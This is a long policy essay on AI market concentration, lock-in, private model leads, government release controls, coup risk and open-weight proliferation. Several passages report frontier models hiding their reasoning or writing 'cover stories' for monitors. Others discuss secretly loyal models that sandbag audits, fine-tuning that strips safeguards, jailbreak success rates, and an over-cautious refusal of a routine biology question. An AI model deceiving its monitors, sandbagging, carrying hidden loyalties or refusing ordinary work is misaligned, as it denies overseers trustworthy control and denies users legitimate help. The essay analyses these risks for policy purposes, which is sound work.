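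Google has long paid for its position in search, including about $20 billion to Apple in 2022, largely to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. In 2024, a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. In 2025, he barred Google from making exclusive deals for search and the Gemini app, but still let it pay to be the default.

The case is now on appeal. State governments want a ban on the payments, arguing that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google replies that competing on the merits never breaks antitrust law (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The size of the payments suggests that many people keep whatever default they get, although some of the money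 may have discouraged Apple from building its own search engine.

Microsoft and Google have the strongest positions in office software. Google's Workspace applications have more than three billion monthly users. But Besanson attributes Microsoft's decision to offer Claude partly to competition from other assistants and partly to regulatory scrutiny, which suggests that a company that controls the software cannot always control which model its customers use.

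### When lock-in is dangerous

Most lock-in costs customers money but gives suppliers little control over anyone's life. For example, an insurer might pay 20% too much for an assistant because retraining its staff to use another would cost even more.

As Marciniak argues, the risk to people's rights is greatest when a service is important, hard to replace and opaque, and its decisions can't be appealed. Suppose a tax office relies on one company's AI agents to choose whom to audit, and no longer has staff who know how to do it. If the company changed how the agents choose, officials might not notice, and even if they did, they couldn't quickly stop using the agents.

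An assistant that advises millions of people can be dangerous without any lock-in. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. A slant in its answers that swayed one user in a thousand would sway 900,000 people. They could switch assistants within minutes, but they would have to notice the slant to switch because of it.

Replacing the underlying model may not help either. If Apple bought its models from a different lab, iPhone owners would still ask Siri. Apple can write the model's instructions, choose its sources and decide which subjects it avoids. The lab's training also affects the answers, but only while Apple keeps buying from that lab.

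In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. People noticed within hours because the replies were so odd. A subtler change, which wouldn't have required a new model, might have lasted much longer. Researchers can look for such changes by repeatedly asking an assistant the same questions. This gets harder as assistants adapt their answers to what they remember about each user, because researchers using a test account may not get the answers a real user gets.

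### What remedies can do

Portability rules let customers take their data to another provider. European law gives people the right to obtain personal data they have provided to a company, but this generally doesn't include what the company has inferred about them. The EU's Data Act, as passed in 2023, also bans cloud providers from charging customers to switch, starting in January 2027. These rules should help most with stored documents and conversations, but customers can't transfer their employees' skill with a particular product.

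The model by Xu and colleagues gives another reason to make experience portable. If a law forces a developer to be completely open, the developer may stop trying to keep its customers and instead charge them more while it still has them. Customers may then adapt the developer's AI model less, even though adapting it has become easier. In some cases this makes society worse off, but the problem can disappear if customers can reuse their experience with another AI model.

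The EU is trying interoperability on Android. In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants access to 11 functions, including voice activation and the ability to act inside other apps. Most of the changes are due by August 2027, and it will be up to rivals to use them (btw.media). Google says that giving outside apps this much access could cause a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Google benefits from keeping rivals out, but its concern is reasonable, because an assistant that can book a taxi or read messages can also do a lot of damage. The order includes privacy and security safeguards.

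A second order requires Google to share search data from January 2027. Whether the data gets used will depend heavily on the terms. Hardly anyone took up Google's first offer, which removed 90 to 100% of unique searches from the data and excluded AI chatbots. Under the new rules, chatbots that search the web can apply, and the price will generally cover Google's extra costs plus a reasonable return.

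But recipients can't use the data to train general-purpose AI models, so the order may help a chatbot find better web pages without improving its model. Google must also remove searches that contain rare terms to protect privacy, and smaller search engines probably have the least data of their own on these searches. A company less than two years old needs more than €50 million in investment to qualify for the data, which rules out most small start-ups.

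Besanson proposes requiring AI labs to serve rivals' applications as well as their own, with some allowance for measurement error and legitimate differences. Assistants that choose among outside services would also have to keep records of those choices for auditors. Besanson regards breaking companies up as a last resort, and Xu and colleagues' finding that integration sometimes improves applications supports this caution. However, a duty of equal service would do little about shaping power, because a lab could serve every application equally well with a model that had the same slant in all of them.

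American courts have also been reluctant to break companies up. In September 2026, a second judge declined to make Google sell its advertising technology businesses, despite having found that it illegally monopolised advertising technology. Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the remedies don't match the offences. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases.

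Court cases are also slow. The government sued Google over search in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for the appeals to be heard as early as 9 December 2026, and they are still arguing about what the existing remedies require. Narayanan and Kapur therefore want rules on portability and interoperability before customers become dependent. They think competition authorities have paid too much attention to chips, cloud computing and models, and too little to the products built on them.

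Many customers already resist lock-in without help from regulators. They use both open and closed models, as Mozilla found, and keep their data to themselves. In July 2026, a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued that open weights help customers avoid lock-in, although many of its members would gain business if customers left the closed labs.

Large companies are best able to resist lock-in because they can refuse to sign a contract that doesn't let them export their data and test other models. Someone who uses the free assistant that comes with a new phone has no contract to negotiate. Rules on defaults and equal access therefore matter most for ordinary users, because competition between model suppliers protects them least.

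## Private capability leads and replaced human labour

Rules on portability and equal service apply only to models that are for sale. When a lab keeps its best model for its own staff, customers can't switch to it and rivals can't undercut it, even if the models the lab sells are perfect commodities.

### Models that nobody can buy

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer think it is safe to release these models, which have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some expect researchers to solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

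These people are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how large the gap is, but part of it is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. That is good evidence of a lead in mathematics, though not necessarily in persuasion or military planning.

Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A lab could still sell products built on such a model to businesses and scientists, which Big Technology suggested in July might be more profitable than selling the model itself. Caution is now also a reason to withhold a model, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a lab was being careful or protecting its advantage.

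Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for its own use of models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. A model also gives its owner less power if the owner can't control it well. According to Mills, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An executive who used such a model to gain power might lose that power to the model. Once a lab can control its model, exclusive access becomes more useful to the lab and more dangerous to everyone else.

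### Governments as gatekeepers

In June 2026, the American government began to influence when some models reach the public. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Trump signed on 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to these models up to 30 days before other outside partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

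Ten days later, the government told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, the Free Press Journal reported. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but officials seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen the method used to find only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

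On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Approval for a broad launch came by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Competition gave customers only partial protection. Someone who lost access to Fable on 12 June could switch to an OpenAI model, but from 26 June to 1 July, most people could not use either company's newest models. A downloaded model would have kept working, although officials could still have pressed its developer not to publish the next one.

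Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June, so this is not only the view of Trump's opponents. Just Security had argued that courts would quickly stop any mandatory scheme without a basis in law. But the government used existing export controls against one company instead of setting up such a scheme, and two weeks later another company agreed to wait.

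The administration reportedly finished its detailed framework in early August but didn't publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain it. In the same piece, Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, warns that officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but secret rules would make it hard to detect.

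Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based in law.

### How a fixed delay can matter more

A lab that holds back a model for six months has a six-month lead over its customers. The value of that lead depends on how fast models improve. If capability doubles every d months, a lab that is L months ahead has

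2^(L/d)

times the capability of its followers. The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast, and capability has no agreed unit. One might think of it as the number of useful experiments a lab's agents can finish in a day.

| Lead | Advantage if capability doubles every 4 months | Advantage if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 8 times |
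| 6 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 9 months | 4.8 times | 512 times |

If progress speeds up fourfold, followers who are six months behind have to cut their delay to six weeks to keep the capability gap the same. Delays also add up. If a lab holds back its model for six months and open-weight developers take another three to match it, users of open models are nine months behind the lab's own staff.

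AI labs have already had private leads of a few months. OpenAI, for example, demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and released it the following April. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that such a lead could become far more valuable once AI does all AI research. They cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would then bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months. In that case, a lab four months ahead would have an advantage like ChatGPT's over GPT-2, a 2019 model whose writing often became incoherent within a few paragraphs.

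Epoch AI found that its index of the best public models' capabilities had risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. At that rate, a six-month lead is worth seven points whether it begins this year or next. But the index tracks models by release date, so a recent acceleration inside a lab would not show up until the lab released the resulting models.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

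Capability might start doubling faster if AI models designed their own successors with little human help, a process usually called recursive self-improvement (Fortune, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also sets the goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

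In November, OpenAI published figures showing that the intern's abilities are uneven. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

Large gains on individual tasks can add up to a modest gain overall. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.85 times as fast. If agents did 90%, it would go ten times as fast. OpenAI's actual speedup is probably below 1.85 times, because the 46% covers only tasks that researchers handed to agents, and experiments still need scarce chips. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its measures of agents' work might suggest.

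Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The lab's internal capability index had risen steadily. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

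Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The October figures are better evidence than his remark, but both could be right if the acceleration is recent. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that researchers can measure a gain in capability only after a model has it. They then have to estimate how much of the gain came from human research and extra compute. AI is clearly making some research work faster, but the progress shown in these figures is far from runaway.

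### Three ways to seize power with AI

A private lead is most dangerous if somebody could use it to take over a country. Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that would make such a coup easier: AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best AI. All three depend on AI far more advanced than existed in April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues wrote. Loyalties, open or secret, also matter mainly once armies and governments use AI widely.

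A president who wants to stay in power illegally needs soldiers and officials, and some of them may refuse. AI systems that obeyed only the president would remove that obstacle. Commodity models don't prevent this and could make it easier, because if one closed lab refuses to supply such systems, another may agree. Conner recounts that the government moved against Anthropic for trying to negotiate its contract to provide AI on classified systems, and that OpenAI signed its own contract with the Defense Department the next day. Whatever limits OpenAI's contract contained, the department had quickly found another supplier. With open weights, a government needs nobody's consent to use the model or to retrain it to stop refusing orders.

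Secret loyalties are harder to notice. A lab's chief executive could tell AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached systems used by the army. Competition helps because an army that buys from several labs can have their models monitor one another. Open weights let outsiders look for hidden behaviour too, but Davidson and colleagues think auditors also need the training data and ideally the code. Neither protection works well if the models all derive from the same one. If ten suppliers adapted the same free model, their versions might all share a hidden loyalty.

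Commodity models have the least effect on exclusive access to more capable AI. A few people with much better AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy could outmanoeuvre everyone else. Competition might shorten their lead, since a lab with rivals has to release good models to keep its customers. But it might lengthen the lead if released models earn so little that a lab gains more by keeping its best model for its own use.

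Access can also become concentrated inside a lab. Executives could demand a model without safeguards and direct more compute to their own projects, while researchers lose access as AI takes over their work. Davidson and colleagues therefore think the risk would still be serious with several equally capable labs, though lower than with only one.

### When rulers no longer need people

Power might become concentrated even if nobody had a private lead and everyone could use the same models. Davidson and colleagues argue that leaders' need for other people's cooperation naturally spreads power through society, and that AI workers and soldiers could end that need. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, military units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. A government also can't collect taxes if its officials stop working, and a factory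 owner has to bargain with workers who can shut down the machines.

Competition between AI providers could weaken workers' bargaining power, because an owner has no reason to pay a worker more than a replacement would cost. Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 and an AI agent can do the job equally well. If a monopolist charges $45,000 for the agent, the clerk can still bargain for nearly that much. If competition pushes the price down to $1,000, the clerk has almost no bargaining power left. The clerk could buy the same agent for $1,000, but buying it wouldn't give the clerk a share in the company.

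Oil-rich countries offer a partial comparison. A government funded by oil revenue depends less on its taxpayers, and the political scientist Michael Ross concluded in a 2015 review that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. Cheap AI differs from oil because ordinary people can use it too. Villagers facing an illegal eviction, for example, could get excellent legal advice for almost nothing. But a court ruling helps them only if somebody enforces it, and a ruler who has replaced human police with machines may not need to enforce it.

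This argument is about a future in which AI can do most work, including soldiering. Agents that fail at more than half of the research tasks that take a few hours are far less capable than that. But a ruler wouldn't have to replace everyone. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

### Reasons for doubt

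Leads in AI have been hard to keep. Davidson and colleagues expected the number of frontier labs to shrink as costs rose, but acknowledged that easier catch-up, theft of models and growing profits could increase it. By Big Technology's count, as many as seven labs may have shared the frontier by July 2026. If rivals keep catching up quickly, exclusive access becomes less of a danger. But fast catch-up doesn't help people whose work AI can do more cheaply, because it spreads the models that replace them.

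Institutions can adapt as well. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found a major oil field in 1969, and it has remained one. Before automating its army, a country could decide that only human soldiers may respond to a domestic uprising and that no single person may command too many autonomous weapons. Davidson and colleagues suggest rules like these, but warn that a war or other crisis could lead governments to deploy AI before such safeguards are ready. In the United States, institutional changes in summer 2026 mostly gave the executive branch more control over AI, with few public rules to restrain it.

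Gradual progress would give institutions more time. DeepMind's October figures and the steady rise of Epoch AI's index both suggest that progress is still gradual, and a shortage of compute may keep it so. If progress stays gradual, a six-month lead probably wouldn't be decisive. Workers could still lose their bargaining power, but more slowly, which would give them time to use it to demand protections.

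### Sharing the strongest models

Davidson and colleagues want labs to share their strongest models with institutions that can check one another, even if the models are too dangerous to release to everyone. Who should get access depends on what the AI can do:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Political strategy | The public if possible, otherwise auditors, all political parties and trusted foreign governments |
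| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, under close monitoring, and later more widely |
| AI research | The lab's employees and independent auditors |
| Weapons design | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |

A legislature could use such a model to question a government's claims or find loopholes in a proposed emergency law. But the side with more compute gets more out of the same model, so the legislature would need its own machines and technical staff, with a budget that the executive can't cut. The June order provides early access for the executive branch and partners it helps choose. Its framework gives Congress and the courts no role, so it does little to check the executive's power.

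Auditors need deeper access than ordinary users because a model with a secret loyalty could deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities. They also need the freedom to publish what they find, because otherwise a lab could suppress their warnings.

Davidson and colleagues warn that a secretly loyal model could serve its owner well while giving the owner's opponents misleading advice. An opposition party should therefore compare answers from several suppliers' models. Cheap, interchangeable models make this affordable, but the comparison helps little if the other models are much weaker.

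Each additional recipient also raises the risk of theft. If 20 institutions each held a copy and each copy had a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 18%. Keeping the model in one place and letting institutions use it through a monitored connection would reduce that risk. But whoever ran the service could watch the institutions or cut them off, so neither the lab nor the executive branch should control it alone.

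Sharing a model that its own developer can't control makes little sense, because every new user would give it another chance to do harm. Legislatures and auditors could still learn what it can do without using it. Davidson and colleagues want labs to disclose the abilities even of models they use only internally, and suggest that regulation could require approval for especially dangerous development. Outsiders could then have a say in whether a lab continues training such a model, as well as whether it releases one.

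## The safety costs of wider access

The main safety objection to commodity models is proliferation, the spread of dangerous abilities to more people. Someone may steal a dangerous model even if only 20 institutions hold it. But if anyone can buy or download it, theft is unnecessary, and some of the people who get it will want to do harm.

Part of the risk comes with any good, cheap model, whether people rent it or download it. If work that used to require a skilled hacker costs a few dollars, more people can try it. Kannegieter argues that commodity models would also weaken the safety teams at the big labs, because one lab's rules matter less when people can use another model. Voluntary standards also get harder to agree on as the number of developers grows. Kannegieter therefore expects that governments will have to step in. He thinks a common fear of terrorists with AI might bring the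 United States and China together, as their fear of the Soviet Union did in the 1970s.

Two problems arise only with open weights. Users can remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. Anthropic could switch off Fable in June only because its customers had no copies. But the ability to switch off everyone's model is also the gatekeeping power that open weights are meant to weaken, so it is hard to reduce that power and still be able to withdraw a model.

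### What happens to safeguards

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, and ban customers who keep trying. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, points out that classifiers and bans require control over access to the model. Once the weights are public, the developer has to rely mainly on training, which users can often undo with a little more training, called fine-tuning. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that Hugging Face had about 7,000 models that people had fine-tuned to remove their safeguards.

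A developer could instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes 6.9-billion-parameter language models trained on data that excluded certain biology texts. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such texts, whereas earlier safeguards had failed after a few dozen steps. But the models could still use this knowledge if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

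Filtering worked less well for specialised models that predict the properties of proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data. This made the models worse at predictions about viruses and left them almost as good at everything else. Fine-tuning on the missing kind of data restored the lost ability, and cost only about $80 in computing time even for the largest model. At least for these protein models, then, filtering is not a good enough reason to consider releasing weights safe, although developers have sometimes cited it as one, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

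Most specialised biology tools have even less protection. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an expert report for governments, says that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Of the best-performing tools, 23% had a high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open. Many of these tools come from scientists rather than AI companies, so rules written for frontier labs might not cover them.

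Closed models are safer, but determined users can get past their safeguards too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt is equally likely to work, each succeeds about 7% of the time. A seller that bans people after two or three suspicious requests would therefore stop most of these attackers, unless they opened new accounts. Someone with their own copy of a model can keep trying indefinitely.

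A closed developer can also fix mistakes. In October 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested an early version with its classifiers turned off. The model rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. If testers found the same fault in an open model after its release, the developer could publish a better version, but anyone who preferred the faulty one could keep it.

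### Competition and safety work

AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but some were much harder to break than others. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the difference usually depended on how much effort and money the company had spent on its defences.

Suppose a task costs $1 to serve and monitoring it for misuse adds five cents. A lab that charges $1.60 can afford the monitoring. But if competition pushes the price down to $1.05, a rival that doesn't monitor can charge $1.04 and take the customers. At $1.05, a lab that monitors also has nothing left to pay for testing before release. Open-weight developers may have no revenue from downloads to pay for that testing either.

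Customers will pay for some kinds of safety. A bank, for example, doesn't want an assistant that leaks its records. But the benefit of preventing a pandemic goes to everyone, so no single customer has much reason to pay extra for it. Governments can solve this problem by requiring every seller to meet the same standard, because then no seller can undercut the others by skipping safety work.

Anthropic's revenue is still well above its cost of serving customers, so price competition probably isn't reducing its safety teams' funding yet. Pressure to release quickly may matter more. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model went on sale four days later. SecureBio had enough time to find one important fault and have it fixed, but three weeks is a short time to look for unexpected faults.

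Labs can also lose customers to competitors by being too careful. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a routine question about how a chemical treatment removes human cells from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a full report for five cents, which an expert graded at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. One question and one judge can't show which model is better at biology, but the example shows how easily a researcher can switch models. A lab that loses customers this way might make its classifiers more accurate, which would be good for everyone, or it might only make them less strict.

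### Evidence on biology

The best public evidence on whether chatbots help beginners with dangerous lab work comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little lab experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks, most of them steps in making a virus. Half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

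AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells and generally got further through each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

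So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models tested are well over a year old. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a chatbot in 2025 could turn an ordinary student into a competent virologist.

AI made a much larger difference on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, sometimes to the level of human experts. The two studies most likely differ because lab work requires manual skills that are hard to learn from text. The models in the lab trial also often got technical details wrong. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, but better text won't necessarily teach anyone to handle cells. Cheap robots or commercial labs that accept orders from strangers might matter more than better text.

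### Evidence on hacking

Computer-based tests are a better guide to a model's practical ability in hacking than in fields that also require laboratory work. AISI tested two leading open models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a closed model that was nearly seven months older. The gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

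Kimi K3 was the next big open release. Its safeguards didn't stop testers from using it for attacks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. On the long 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten tries. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never took full control of the target, which the best models did about half the time.

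An attacker can run a program many times, and one that succeeds once in ten tries has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders or alarms. In a well-run company, the first few failures might alert the security team. A small clinic with old software and no security team is more like the simulation.

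Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. The earlier gap of four to seven months would put open models at that level between August and November. Kimi K3 hadn't reached it in July, and AISI warns that the earlier gap may not hold for this jump. Defenders should probably still plan for open models to catch up within months rather than years.

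### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose each of n people or organisations that hold a model has a chance p of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000, the risk is about 0.1% with ten holders, 1% with a hundred, 9.5% with a thousand, and 63% with 10,000. The strongest simple argument against wide access is that even a group of very trustworthy holders becomes dangerous if it is large enough.

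However, the 1 in 10,000 figure is made up, and nobody knows the real number. If it were 1 in 10 million, 10,000 holders would be no more dangerous than ten are in the example. The figure should also count only the risk the model adds beyond what people could do without it. In the 2025 lab trial, the model's added effect was too small to detect in the main result.

The holders' risks may not be independent, since they all have the same model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model can help cause a catastrophe, in which case each holder's yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, and a 90% chance that it can't. The average holder's risk is still 1 in 10,000, but with 10,000 holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year falls from 63% to about 10%. But if the model does turn out to be dangerous, we should expect about ten catastrophes a year instead of one. Testing before release is valuable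 in this situation because it can show whether the model is dangerous while there is still time to keep it private.

Holders also differ in what they want. Suppose 9,980 of the 10,000 would never misuse the model and the other 20 each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about the same, at 64%. If vetting kept out 19 of those 20 people, the risk would fall to 5%, even though nearly 10,000 others still had access. With open weights, anyone determined to do harm can get a copy as soon as the model is public, so another thousand hospitals downloading it would add almost nothing to the risk.

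The number of such people is very uncertain. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, many predicted uses of AI by terrorists remain hypothetical, and terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones. This preference offers some reassurance about today's expensive frontier models, but commoditization makes them cheaper and easier to use. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, October 2026) notes that British and American government testers now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. In a test of 27 models on terrorist misuse, about a third of the answers gave usable help, and open models without safeguards complied with almost every request (Deutscher Präventionstag, *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical*, 2026).

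Safeguards lower each holder's chance of carrying out a successful attack. If they stopped nine out of ten attempts, 10,000 holders would pose the same 9.5% risk as 1,000 holders without safeguards. Good defences also help, because an attack is less likely to succeed against a clinic that has repaired its software. But to make 10,000 holders as safe as ten, safeguards and defences together would have to cut each holder's chance about a thousandfold. That may be possible for some kinds of hacking, where one repair can protect every computer that installs it, but it is much less plausible for pandemics.

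### Restricting the most dangerous abilities

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that broad access will always help defenders more than attackers. In a July 2026 statement from Anthropic, he worries that future models could help people make pandemic viruses quickly from widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He opposes a ban on open weights and instead wants mandatory tests for biological, hacking and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

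Anthropic competes with open models, so it would gain from rules that slowed them down. But Amodei also argued against barring American companies from using Chinese open models, even though a bar would have protected Anthropic more directly. He reasoned that terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks even China might agree to it because it has its own reasons to fear biological attacks.

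Some developers already run such tests voluntarily. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned a copy to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this copy still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its threshold for high biological risk. Thinking Machines used a different standard for its Inkling models, asking mainly whether the models would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Four outside organisations helped to test them, according to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

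This second standard makes sense for one release, since withholding a model does little good if people can download something equally dangerous. But it can fail over a series of releases. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its release made little difference, and the risk keeps rising. A single careless developer can also raise the baseline for everyone. The think tank CFG points out that developers share no standards for these decisions, so each relies on its own judgement.

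A fixed limit would avoid this. Regulators could, for example, ban publishing any model that makes beginners much more likely to succeed at dangerous lab work, whatever other models are available. They would need a reliable way to measure that effect, but trials like the one by Hong and colleagues take months, and several newer models may be on sale before the results arrive.

### Releasing widely and building defences

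Konwinski thinks that if AI could threaten the whole species, more of the best researchers should be working on the problem, without having to join a secretive lab. But he also says openness should have limits. He proposes a research commons for scientists from many institutions, which wouldn't have to publish the weights of every model it built. It could keep the most dangerous models on shared machines where staff monitored their use. Several thousand researchers could then look for faults in these models without every would-be attacker getting a copy. Someone would still have to decide who got in, so the commons would need fair admission rules and an owner independent of the labs.

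Other supporters of open weights put more trust in defence. IISD's summary of the 2026 international safety report lists ways to make society more resilient, such as protecting critical infrastructure and preparing institutions for new threats. These measures are worthwhile under any policy, because weights can leak and safeguards on closed models can fail. They are a weaker argument for releasing a dangerous model now, since defences take time to install and nobody can withdraw the model if those defences fail.

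Some researchers who worry most about losing control of AI think publishing model weights could be worthwhile even if it led to many deaths. COVID-19 killed perhaps 30 million people. If publishing models that can help amateurs make biological weapons raised the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by a third of a percentage point, it would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. But publication would also let outside researchers study how the models work inside and let the public see what AI can do. If this made an AI takeover even slightly less likely, it might save more lives than the added pandemic risk would take. On this view, publication stops being worthwhile once models can greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help.

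This argument depends on how much safety research benefits from access to the largest models. Outside researchers have mostly used small open models, which are cheaper to run and less dangerous. Publishing only the small models might bring most of the benefit, and labs could let outsiders study the larger ones under supervision. The people who would die in the meantime also haven't agreed to the trade.

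### Accepting some concentration

Critics of wide access to the strongest AI argue that the world may not survive it. A society can protect itself against one new weapon and still be helpless against the next. Deterrence has worked for nuclear weapons partly because so few countries have them. If advanced AI made comparable weapons cheap, someone would have to stop people from building such AI, and enforcement would become harder as training costs fell. These critics tend to conclude that a few governments should control the strongest AI, and that the important question is how citizens can control those governments.

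In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar agrees that a sole developer would have no rivals pushing it to neglect safety, and that misuse by outsiders would be much less likely. But she thinks regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards could manage these risks without a monopoly. The race to become the sole developer could also be dangerous, because losing it would mean losing almost everything. She notes that some measures help with both safety risks and concentration of power. For example, an audit that checks whether anyone has tampered with a model's goals can expose a hidden plan by the model's owner as well as a fault in the AI.

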